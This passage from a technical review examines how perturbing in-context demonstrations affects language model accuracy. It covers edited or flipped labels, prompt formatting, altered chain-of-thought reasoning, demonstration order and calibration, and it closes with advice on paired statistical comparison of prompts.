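Most of the damage occurs in smaller models and when at least three quarters of the demonstrations are edited. Llama 2 7B scored 96.4% without any demonstrations, so the experiment mainly measures how much edited demonstrations hurt performance, rather than how much help is lost by editing them. Every zero-shot score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 110, which suggests that the test set had about 110 reviews. Averaging over 100 draws reduces the effect of which demonstrations were chosen, but not the effect of which queries were chosen.

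Qiu and colleagues conclude that a demonstration can be correct and still be harmful. They define the usefulness of demonstration i by the change in the error rate R when it is removed:

$$\Delta R(D, i) = R(D \setminus i) - R(D)$$

A negative value means that the model makes fewer errors without the demonstration. They explain the harm by what they call contextual evidence shift. On this account, a model infers from the demonstrations both the task and the kind of input to expect, and edited demonstrations pull that inference away from ordinary reviews. The model gives each demonstration a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the edited ones (the set I) have a combined weight of

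$$m = \sum_{i \in I} w_i$$

If the explanation is right, errors on ordinary queries should rise with m, and errors on edited queries should usually fall.

The neutral-facts condition replaces the reviews with sentences such as "The sun rises in the east." to test whether any change to the inputs would cause the same loss. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 4 points with neutral facts and 33 with edited reviews, and the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models lost almost nothing with neutral facts. So the edited reviews have an effect of their own. But Llama 2 7B lost 14 points with neutral facts, a third of the 43 it lost with edited reviews, which is more than the "mild" degradation the paper describes.

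But the control does not rule out a simpler explanation. In the edited demonstration, "wonderful" appears with the label "negative". If the model gives little weight to "can't", it is in effect shown praise labelled as negative, which is almost the same as flipped labels. Neutral facts contain no praise, so they cannot reproduce this effect. Qiu and colleagues partly accept the point, since they suggest the model may learn to reverse sentiment and do the same with ordinary reviews. If so, their result is closer to the flipped-label experiments than to a general finding about correct demonstrations. A better control would keep the negated wording but restore the usual link between praise and a positive label, for instance "I can't say how long it runs, but this film is wonderful", labelled "positive".

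The team also tested the same prompts on edited queries:

| Model (accuracy on edited queries, %) | No demonstrations | All original | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |

Of the 15 models in the full results, 11 did better on edited queries with edited demonstrations than with original ones, as the explanation predicts. The simpler explanation predicts this too, because a model that has learned to link "wonderful" with "negative" will correctly label a sentence beginning "I can't say". For six of the 15, edited demonstrations were still worse than none. The results for Gemma 4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B are a problem for both explanations, because correct examples of negated reviews made these models worse at negated reviews.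 With those examples, Qwen3.5 2B gave the wrong one of two labels 84% of the time.

The theory is hard to refute because nobody measures the weights independently, and some set of weights will fit almost any result. For example, edited sentences that looked less like the originals did less damage when the proportion of edited demonstrations was low. A change of input distribution alone would suggest more damage, but the theory fits the result if the model gives unusual-looking demonstrations less weight. Some evidence does suggest that the weights are unequal. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations edited, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when the four originals came first, farthest from the query, and 72.9% when their positions were random. Such differences need some caution, because the paper gives two averages, 80.3% and 88.2%, for the same model with 24 randomly placed edits. Qiu and colleagues describe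 the theory as an abstraction and not a full account of the mechanism.

Their reasoning tasks are better evidence that correct demonstrations can do harm, because the edits leave the answers unchanged and don't attach any word to the opposite label. In logic puzzles, they added distracting facts and rearranged the premises of all 8 demonstrations. On the hardest puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its zero-shot score of 53.0%, while Qwen3.5 27B lost only half a point. In maths problems, they added irrelevant numbers to all 16 demonstrations, and Llama 2 7B fell from 50.5% to 28.2% on the complex problems. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did not score lower on those problems. The paper reports tests with neutral facts and edited queries only for SST-2, so the reasoning results support the claim of harm but don't test the explanation for it.

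### Inputs without labels, labels without inputs

When Min and colleagues listed only the inputs or only the labels, the scores came out close to the zero-shot baseline or below it.

This result alone could just mean that half of a demonstration contains too little information. A more revealing comparison replaces the missing half with useless text. Unrelated sentences with random labels give the model no more information about the task's inputs than a list of labels does, but they keep the paired format. With these, MetaICL under direct scoring kept 95% of the improvement from demonstrations in classification and 82% in multiple choice. Real inputs paired with random English words keep the format without showing the task's labels. Under channel scoring, they preserved 82% of the improvement for MetaICL and 87% for GPT-J in classification, and 86% and 75% in multiple choice. In all these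 cases, deleting the useless half made the score significantly worse.

A likely reason is that a model continues the pattern in its prompt. After three reviews without labels and then the query, another review is a more likely continuation than the word "negative". Direct scoring still forces a choice between the permitted labels, but the choice then depends on two very small probabilities. To test whether the content of the inputs matters, an experimenter should therefore replace the inputs rather than delete them, since deletion also breaks the pattern.

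### Separators, casing and templates

Most prompts could be laid out differently without changing their meaning. One way to test the effect of layout is to write a second template by hand. Min and colleagues did this and found that random labels still lowered performance only slightly. The hand-written templates were not consistently better than the minimal ones. But some of these templates change more than the layout. For hateful tweets, the labels "hate" and "non-hate" become "against" and "favor", so a difference in score could come from the label words. The template for poems only adds "The sentiment is:" before the label, which makes it a cleaner comparison.

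Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, avoid such side effects by defining in advance which formats count as equivalent. They describe a format as a series of fields, each with a name, a separator and a slot for text. In the running prompt, the names are "Review" and "Sentiment", the separator is a colon and a space, and a line break joins the fields. An equivalent format may change the capitals, the separators, the joining characters and the numbering of answer options, but it must keep the names. "REVIEW - ... || SENTIMENT - ..." is equivalent to the original, but "Opinion: ..." is not because it changes a name. Separators that match in the original must change together, and the query always has the same format as the demonstrations.

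For formats p₁ to pₙ, sensitivity is the gap between the best and the worst accuracy:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i A(p_i) - \min_i A(p_i)$$

Running every format on every query would be expensive, so their tool, FormatSpread, treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. For each format i, the tool records the number of queries tried, Nᵢ, and the number answered correctly, Sᵢ. It then repeats these steps:

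1. Draw a plausible accuracy for each format from the distribution Beta(αᵢ + Sᵢ, βᵢ + Nᵢ − Sᵢ), where αᵢ and βᵢ encode any prior expectation.
2. Run the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new queries.
3. Update the two counts for that format.

Draws for formats with few queries vary widely, so the tool still tries these formats sometimes, but it uses most queries on the promising ones. It uses half its budget to look for the best format, then looks for the worst in the same way, starting from the counts it already has.

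Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 tasks with one or five demonstrations, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed. With 10 random formats per task, the median spread across the open models was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every setting with LLaMA-2, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter version, was 76 points. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. For GPT-3.5, tested over 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The two medians are not directly comparable, because testing more formats can increase the spread but not reduce it. The spreads were larger when an answer counted only if it began with the expected text, so the scoring method may account for part of the sensitivity.

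The format could also change which model scored higher. When either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 led by at least 2 points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so an experimenter cannot find one best format and use it for every model.

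Comparing the original and perturbed prompts in several layouts can show whether the loss depends on a particular layout.

### Format sensitivity in newer models

Changes in punctuation alone had small effects in some later tests. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found no notable difference between commas, semicolons and vertical bars as list separators. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which tests questions about images, Gemma 3 scored between 76.6% and 78.1% across 16 combinations of punctuation and option numbering. These tests changed the layout of the question itself, so they do not show how the models would respond to reformatted demonstrations.

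*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families for consistency, the share of prompt versions on which a model gives its most common answer to a question. When the layout changed, consistency was 0.873 on questions with a correct answer and 0.743 on questions about opinions and values. When the instruction was reworded, it was 0.938 and 0.888, so layout affected answers more than wording did. Consistency cannot be converted into a spread in accuracy, because two layouts can produce different errors but the same total score.

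Larger changes in presentation still considerably affect some models. *AcuityBench* (2026) presented 527 medical cases both as exam-style questions and as conversations and had models judge how urgent each case was. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 12.6 points higher on the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7 points higher on the conversations, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both. Turning a question into a conversation changes its wording too, so the gaps are not purely an effect of layout.

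Length is another possible confound, since more elaborate layouts use more tokens. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) addresses this by padding the shorter prompts. The average sensitivity score was 0.391 overall and 0.394 among prompts whose lengths differed by no more than 5%, so differences in length do not seem to explain the effect. The best layout again varied, and the most successful one ranked first in only 12 of 28 combinations of model and task.

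### When the format improves and the answers do not

A single accuracy score may not distinguish learning how to present an answer from learning how to find it. *When Demonstrations Fail* (Piao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately for six models that take both audio and text. The models transcribed speech, recognised a speaker's emotion or gender, and answered questions about audio clips. Their answers also had to follow a format, such as all capitals, or include step-by-step reasoning.

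The team removed written guidance in stages while keeping the audio and the correctly formatted answers in the demonstrations. The first prompt described both the task and the required format, the second described only the task, and the third contained only audio clips and answers. The table shows how often some of the models followed the format, averaged over one to eight demonstrations. It excludes the question-answering task, which makes no sense without its questions.

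| Model (answers in the required format, %) | No demonstrations, full instructions | Demonstrations, full instructions | No format instructions | Audio and answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 53.4 | 97.8 | 89.6 | 96.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.7 | 98.8 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 80.2 | 93.6 | 79.7 | 88.6 |

With full instructions, a single demonstration brought Phi-4-Multimodal close to its best compliance, but task accuracy barely changed as demonstrations were added. Whether the demonstrations appear to work very well or to do almost nothing therefore depends on whether a test measures compliance or accuracy. Removing the task description then raised compliance for most models, though it often lowered accuracy when they gave short answers without reasoning. The stages remove instructions from the query as well as from the demonstrations, so the later losses do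 not show how much the model relied on the demonstrations' text alone.

Piao and colleagues then shuffled the answers among the audio clips for two of the models, using the prompts without instructions. Compliance did not change. Transcription became noticeably worse, emotion recognition stayed about the same, and gender recognition got worse only in Qwen2.5-Omni, and only with larger numbers of demonstrations. The team concludes that the models mostly use demonstrations to learn the format and the possible answers.

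That conclusion is weaker than it looks for emotion and gender, because shuffling leaves about half the gender labels and a quarter of the emotion labels correct by chance, whereas it pairs almost every transcript with the wrong recording. The transcription result also shows that these models use the pairing to some extent, perhaps to recognize that the task is transcription.

In a further test, the team blocked the models' attention to either the audio or the answers in the demonstrations. When the models could not attend to the answers, their accuracy on emotion and gender fell almost to zero. Guessing between two genders would give about 50%, so the models must have stopped giving usable answers, and the score is weak evidence about whether they could still tell the voices apart.

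## Altering the worked reasoning in demonstrations

A reasoning step is harder to change than a label, because a wrong step must still look like a plausible one and later steps build on its result. Take this demonstration:

```
Question: A box holds 6 pens. Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away
4 pens. How many pens does she have left?
Reasoning: Mia buys 3 × 6 = 18 pens. She gives away 4, so she
has 18 - 4 = 14 pens left.
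Answer: 14
```

Suppose an experimenter changes the 18 in the first equation to 20. If the second step uses the 20, it gives 16, and the final answer is also wrong. Keeping the answer at 14 requires a second false equation, 20 − 4 = 14. If the second step stays the same, it uses an 18 that no earlier step produced. A single error therefore always causes another change, and the experimenter has to choose which one.

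| Version | Reasoning | Answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from another problem | A train covers 50 km in one hour and 30 km in the next, so it covers 50 + 30 = 80 km. | 14 | The step-by-step style |
| Wrong equation, right answer | Mia buys 3 × 6 = 20 pens. She gives away 4, so she has 20 − 4 = 14 pens left. | 14 | Topic, plan and order |
| Steps in the wrong order | She gives away 4, so she has 18 − 4 = 14 pens left. Mia buys 3 × 6 = 18 pens. | 14 | Every statement |
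| Placeholders | Mia buys β × α = γ pens. She gives away δ, so she has γ − δ = ε pens left. | ε | Topic, plan, order and validity |

The placeholder version also needs a new question that introduces the letters ("A box holds α pens"). Its reasoning is still valid, so it tests whether the particular numbers matter, not whether the reasoning has to be correct. By contrast, Qiu and colleagues changed only the questions when they added irrelevant facts to logic and maths demonstrations.

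### False statements in a sensible plan

Prompting with worked reasoning is called chain-of-thought prompting. Two papers from 2022 altered parts of such prompts, using models that are now old. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) worked mainly with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. They divided the reasoning into symbols (such as numbers, dates and names), patterns (equations or recurring sentence structures) and the remaining text, and altered one of these at a time. Their baseline was a prompt whose demonstrations had answers but no reasoning.

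| Task (PaLM 62B, % solved) | Answers only | Intact reasoning | Placeholders | Wrong patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 10.1 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 24.4 |
| Date calculations | 31.6 | 45.2 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 71.1 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 46.0 |

The maths problems are school-level word problems from GSM8K, where a wrong pattern is a false equation such as 5 + 3 = 7. False equations removed only 3 of the 17 points that the reasoning had added. False statements did not noticeably hurt performance on dates and sorting.

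On the sports task, by contrast, the score fell below both the answers-only score and the 50% expected from guessing. The reasoning in this task names a player's sport and the sport that an action belongs to, and the sentence being judged is plausible only if the two match, so a wrong sport changes which answer the reasoning supports. The model seems to have picked up a misleading rule, much as a model can with flipped labels.

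Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the exact symbols mostly don't matter. The maths and sorting results fit that conclusion, but on the date task the placeholders removed more than half of the gain. For the sports task, the table shows the placeholder score when only the action was replaced. Replacing the player as well lowered the score to 53.0%.

They also deleted parts of the maths reasoning. Without the equations, the model solved 21.5% of the problems, keeping about two thirds of the gain over answers alone, perhaps because the sentences still gave intermediate results such as "4 more toys". With only the equations, it solved 10.0%, no more than with answers alone. Changing the people and objects lowered the score more than making the equations false. The model scored 16.6% when the question was about Shawn's toys but the reasoning was about Teddy's cookies, with the same numbers.

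### True equations in a useless plan

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) defined invalid reasoning differently in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They kept the opening sentences that restate the question and rewrote the rest by hand so that it no longer logically led to the answer. In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35, leaving 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer.

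Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put false equations into a sensible plan and kept the surrounding words. Wang, Min and colleagues used eight invalid maths demonstrations in which every equation is true but the plan makes no sense, and they changed most of the words. One result can't be inferred from the other, because a model might ignore an arithmetic error but need a sensible plan, or the reverse.

Wang, Min and colleagues also jumbled the order of valid reasoning and, separately, replaced it with reasoning about other people, objects and numbers. They tested four models on 800 GSM8K problems:

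| Model (correct answers, %) | Answers only | Intact reasoning | Invalid plan | Jumbled order | Irrelevant reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

The main finding of Wang, Min and colleagues is that invalid reasoning achieves over 80 to 90% of the performance of valid reasoning. text-davinci-002 scored 39.5 with invalid reasoning and 48.5 with valid reasoning, a ratio of 81%, but it scored 15.4 with no reasoning in the demonstrations. Valid reasoning therefore added 33 points, and invalid reasoning added 24, or 73% as many. Of the 196 problems that the model solved with only one of the two prompts, it solved 134 with the valid one and 62 with the invalid one. Wang, Min and colleagues cite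 the 62 as a sign that validity and success are only loosely connected, but a ratio of more than two to one still means that valid reasoning helped.

When text-davinci-002 reached the right answer after invalid demonstrations, its own reasoning was almost always sound, so it had not copied the bad plans. It did copy the other defects: 15 of 20 sampled outputs contained irrelevant reasoning after irrelevant demonstrations, and 14 of 20 had sentences in an illogical order after demonstrations with jumbled sentences. One possible reason for the difference is that each invalid plan goes wrong in its own way, which leaves no rule to imitate, as with random labels, while irrelevant demonstrations all follow the simple rule of writing about something other than the question. If so, the score of 11.0% mostly measures how far irrelevant reasoning misled the model, rather than how much relevant reasoning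 had helped it.

The final answers in these demonstrations also changed in some versions. In the irrelevant version, new numbers produced new answers, so the demonstration for the chocolate problem ended with 21, which was wrong, and its reasoning was off topic. Another version used sentences from a different problem but kept the original numbers and answer, and text-davinci-002 scored 32.8% with it. Even the invalid plans changed one of the eight maths answers, from 33 to 37, and two of the four answers in a separate set of factual questions.

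An experimenter can separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer by testing four prompts: intact reasoning with the right answer, intact reasoning with a wrong answer, altered reasoning with the right answer, and altered reasoning with a wrong answer. The two wrong-answer prompts should use the same wrong answers.

Flan-PaLM was the exception, since no alteration affected its maths score. Its instruction tuning had included worked solutions to this kind of problem. Apparently, demonstrations with any reasoning, however poor, prompted it to write out steps, while demonstrations with only answers prompted it to answer immediately. The gain over an answers-only prompt therefore includes the benefit of writing out any steps at all. To measure what the content of the demonstrations adds, a test also needs a zero-shot baseline that instructs the model to reason step by step.

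### Whether worked demonstrations still help

Many newer models write out their steps without being shown how. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing 1 to 16 randomly chosen GSM8K demonstrations on three models from 2024. They extracted the answers both with a fixed rule that looked for the marker that precedes the answer in the dataset's own solutions and with a follow-up prompt that asked the model for its final number.

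| Model (correct answers, %) | Zero-shot, question only | Zero-shot, "step by step" | k = 1, fixed rule | k = 1, follow-up | k = 16, fixed rule | k = 16, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 60.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 3.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 10.6 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 79.3 |

With one demonstration, Qwen already solved 86.9% of the problems when scored with the follow-up prompt, but it often failed to use the marker that the fixed rule required. Its score under the fixed rule therefore overstated the gain in reasoning, rising from 3.0% to 81.1% as demonstrations were added. Demonstrations lowered the score of Mathstral, a model specialised in maths, by both measures. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of matching the style and format of the dataset's solutions. Demonstrations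 that the models had written themselves did better, but they beat the step-by-step instruction by at most 3 points, for Llama, and never beat it for Mathstral.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar fault in common evaluation software, which took the last number in the output as the answer even when the model had put its answer in a box earlier. After they corrected this, zero-shot prompting matched or beat eight worked demonstrations in most settings for recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series. Weaker or older models, including Llama 2 7B, still gained from demonstrations.

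Cheng and colleagues then damaged the demonstrations given to three Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, either by replacing half or all of the text with "XXX" or by shuffling the words. Accuracy hardly fell in most settings, even when the original demonstrations were solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They explain this by saying that the models tend to ignore the demonstrations. But the models had done about as well with zero-shot prompting as with intact demonstrations, so there was almost no gain to lose. Accuracy would also have held steady if the models had processed every step but gained no accuracy from doing so.

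The evidence on models trained to reason before answering is mixed. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models, from the Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families, demonstrations consisting of R1's solutions to problems similar to each query. On a 2025 mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on hard science questions were smaller. One cause was copying. In one case, the demonstration and the query both used the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied a step about splitting them into two groups, although the query was about divisibility by 22. Altering the reasoning in such a demonstration could raise accuracy simply because it leaves less to copy.

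*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite for distilled R1 models on the 2024 competition. A single demonstration gave the best score at three model sizes, improving on direct prompting by 303% to 467%, and more demonstrations rarely helped further. An improvement of 467% multiplies the score by 5.67, so the 32-billion-parameter model's direct score cannot have been above 18%. With a baseline that low, the direct prompt or the scoring may have understated the model's ability, as in the GSM8K evaluations.

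Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, also found gains, with far more demonstrations. On geometry problems, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 with thinking mode on rose from 66.2% with 16 worked demonstrations to 73.1% with 128. With thinking mode off, it scored 65.8% with 128. The rise does not show that 16 demonstrations were better than none, but perturbing the larger prompt could remove the gain of about 7 points.

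On reasoning tasks, Chung and colleagues found that demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the query did consistently worse than dissimilar or unselected ones, because problems that look alike can require different methods. This may also explain part of the harm that Wang, Liang and colleagues saw, since they used only similar demonstrations. Chung and colleagues also found that the order of the demonstrations mattered more as their number grew.

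### Checking for a gain first

These results disagree too much for anyone to assume that worked demonstrations help a particular model. An experimenter can find out before writing any altered reasoning:

1. Run four prompts on the same queries: the question alone, the question with an instruction to reason step by step, demonstrations with answers only, and intact worked demonstrations.
2. Extract the answers in a way that does not depend on the format in the demonstrations, and count separately the outputs from which no answer can be extracted.
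3. Compare the worked demonstrations with the better of the two zero-shot prompts. Go on to the perturbations only if the lead is clearly larger than the variation between different sets of demonstrations.

Whether worked demonstrations seem to help can depend on the baseline. In Pushkin and colleagues' results for Llama, 16 worked demonstrations appear to add 12 points to the score for the question alone, but they score 2 points lower than the step-by-step instruction.

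If there is no gain, altered reasoning can still lower the score, but the drop would show only that bad demonstrations do harm. Switching to a weaker model would restore the gain, but the result would apply only to that model. A better option is a task whose method appears only in the demonstrations. In the pen problem, the reasoning could always subtract one faulty pen per box, a rule that isn't in any of the questions. A second prompt would subtract two per box, with the answers changed to match. For a query about 5 boxes of 10 pens with 6 given away, the two rules give 39 and 34, so the model's answer shows which rule it followed, if either. Running both prompts again without the reasoning would show whether the model could have worked out the rule from the answers alone.

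## Reordering the demonstrations and allowing for chance

In older models, changing only the order of the demonstrations could change accuracy by almost 40 points. An experimenter can test order like any other feature, but also has to account for it when testing labels, inputs or reasoning.

Reordering the demonstrations is an unusually clean perturbation because it keeps every word in the prompt. The three demonstrations in the running prompt have 6 possible orders, four would have 24, and eight would have 40,320, so an experimenter can try every order only when there are very few demonstrations.

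### Large swings in older models

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took four SST-2 demonstrations, two positive and two negative, and tried all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. The team found no common pattern among the good orders, and a good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next smaller version. The rankings of the 24 orders on the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

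Larger models' accuracy varied less on some tasks but not others. On SST-2, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest, but the largest model's was still 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective or objective. These figures combine results from several sets of demonstrations, each tried in up to 24 orders, so they don't isolate the effect of order.

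*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports that reordering four SST-2 demonstrations changed the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. The paper's simplest example has two demonstrations, one negative film review and one positive. Accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive review first.

Zhao and colleagues trace much of this to two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to predict the most frequent label in the prompt, and recency bias is a tendency to predict the labels near its end. Recency bias can outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive demonstrations and then one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative, although the test set was balanced. On factual questions with four demonstrations, the model gave each of the first two answers in the prompt about 8 percentage points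 more often than it was correct, the third 14.3 points more often and the fourth 16.1.

Recency doesn't explain everything. Lu and colleagues compared the six possible sequences of two positive and two negative labels and found that the ranking of these sequences also looked random from one model to the next. If recency were the full explanation, the same sequences should do badly in every model.

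Both teams found that bad prompts tend to produce predictions skewed toward one label. A model may still be able to tell good reviews from bad ones but use the wrong cut-off. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, accuracy reached 94% when the probability needed to count a review as positive was raised from 0.5 to 0.68.

Their correction, contextual calibration, needs no labelled data. The experimenter replaces the query with a meaningless input such as "N/A", then divides each label's probability for the real query by its probability for the meaningless one. In one prompt, the model rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. A review that it rated 58% positive and 42% negative would score 0.58/0.618 ≈ 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 ≈ 1.10 for negative, so the prediction would change to negative. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model with four SST-2 demonstrations, calibration raised average accuracy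 from 59.1% to 79.9%, but the standard deviation across sets fell only from 10.2 to 7.8 points. Lu and colleagues also found that large differences between orders remained after calibration. A test of order should report how often the model predicts each label, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the cut-off has moved.

The same biases can distort a test of labels. Flipping the labels in the running prompt reverses the pairing, but it also changes the most frequent label and the last one. An experimenter can avoid this distortion by using equal numbers of each label and putting each label last equally often.

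### Order compared with selection

The swings are usually smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering demonstrations with the effect of choosing different ones. They tested GPT-5 Nano and 14 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each dataset, they drew 10 sets of demonstrations, put each set in 10 random orders and scored all 100 prompts on the same 500 test items. They measured order sensitivity as the standard deviation of the scores across the orders of one set, averaged over the sets. To measure selection sensitivity, they sorted each set in a standard way, applied the same shuffle to all of them and took the standard deviation of the scores across sets, averaged over the shuffles.

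On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.97 points across orders and 2.25 across sets, which is 14% more. The gap was 9% on classification tasks and 46% on tasks where the model writes out an answer. Individual models varied a good deal:

| Model | Standard deviation across orders (points) | Across sets (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
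| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

In some cases, scores varied with order much more than average. On DBPedia, where the model sorts texts into 14 topics, the standard deviation across orders was 8.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In a separate search over 128 orders, this model averaged 32.6% on DBPedia, but scored 63.7% with the order that had done best on 1,000 other questions.

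Li and colleagues conclude that order matters about as much as selection. Their two measures overlap, however. The accuracy of set i in order j is

$$a_{ij} = \mu + s_i + o_j + c_{ij}$$

where μ is the overall average, sᵢ is how much better or worse the set is than average, oⱼ is the same for the shuffle, and cᵢⱼ is the interaction, meaning how well this shuffle suits this particular set. Changing the order of one set changes o and c, while changing the set under one shuffle changes s and c. Roughly, then,

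$$\text{SD}_{\text{order}}^2 = \sigma_o^2 + \sigma_c^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{SD}_{\text{selection}}^2 = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_c^2$$

The shared term pulls the ratio towards 1. There is also little reason to expect that moving, say, the third demonstration to the front would help every set, so σₒ is probably small. If it is zero, the averages imply that σ_c is 1.97 points and σₛ is √(2.25² − 1.97²) ≈ 1.1 points. Order would then matter more than the choice of demonstrations, although this is a rough estimate from averages over many models and datasets.

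The interaction term also includes chance variation. If two orders gave different results on 10% of the queries and neither was better in general, their accuracies on 500 queries would still differ by about one percentage point on average.

### Effects that depend on other choices

Because of such interactions, measuring the effect of order with only one combination of the other choices can be badly misleading. In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured the effect with one fixed combination of demonstrations, the pool of labelled examples they came from, and the split into training and test data. They then averaged the effect over 20 combinations. For Flan-T5 on SST-2, the standard deviation across orders was 3.0 points of macro-F1 with the single combination but only 0.9 on average. A single combination can also understate an effect.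 For Zephyr-7B, the effect of choosing different demonstrations was 0.4 points with one combination and 0.7 on average.

To compare order with the other factors, Pecher and colleagues compute an importance score:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{SD from order} - \text{SD from the other factors}}{\text{overall SD}}$$

The SD from order is the averaged figure described above. The SD from the other factors is the SD of the scores after averaging over orders for each combination. Order had a mean importance of −0.28 on two-class tasks and 0.16 on tasks with more classes, and it often mattered more in prompts with minimal formatting. Adding demonstrations had no consistent effect on the importance of order.

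The paper concludes that in-context learning is not consistently sensitive to order. But a score is above zero only if order causes more variation than all the other factors together. Reordering changed Flan-T5's results on SST-2 by 0.9 points even though its score was −0.47. The other factors included new test queries for each split, a source of variation that is absent from a perturbation test with fixed queries. The negative scores therefore don't justify ignoring order, but they are a good reason to measure its effect with more than one set of demonstrations.

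### The same queries in both conditions

In a test of labels or reasoning, the original and perturbed prompts need the same queries and the same demonstrations in the same positions. Judging by Li and colleagues' averages, the difference between two prompts with unrelated demonstrations has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a 3-point drop could easily be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues search for good orders by having the model generate unlabelled test inputs and choosing the orders whose predictions are spread most evenly over the labels, which improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms. But if an experimenter chooses the order that works best for the original prompt and reuses it for the perturbed one, only the original benefits from the search, and the perturbation looks more harmful than it is, a bias that random orders avoid.

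Using the same queries also makes the comparison much more precise. In an invented test with 500 queries, accuracy falls from 80% to 77%:

| Number of queries | Right with the perturbed prompt | Wrong with the perturbed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the original prompt | 380 | 20 |
| Wrong with the original prompt | 5 | 95 |

An analyst who knew only the two accuracies would have to treat them as coming from separate groups of queries. The standard error of the difference would be

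$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500} + \frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{500}} \approx 0.026$$

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, would be 3 ± 5.1 points. This includes zero, so the drop could be due to chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead. He writes about comparing two models, but the method works equally well for two prompts. A query counts as 1 if its answer turned wrong, −1 if it turned right and 0 if nothing changed. The mean is 0.03, and the variance is the share of changed answers minus the square of the mean. This gives a standard error of

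$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 - 0.03^2}{500}} \approx 0.0099$$

and an interval of 3 ± 1.9 points, which excludes zero. The interval is narrower because a query that is hard with one prompt is usually hard with the other, and taking differences removes this shared variation. Here the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.86.

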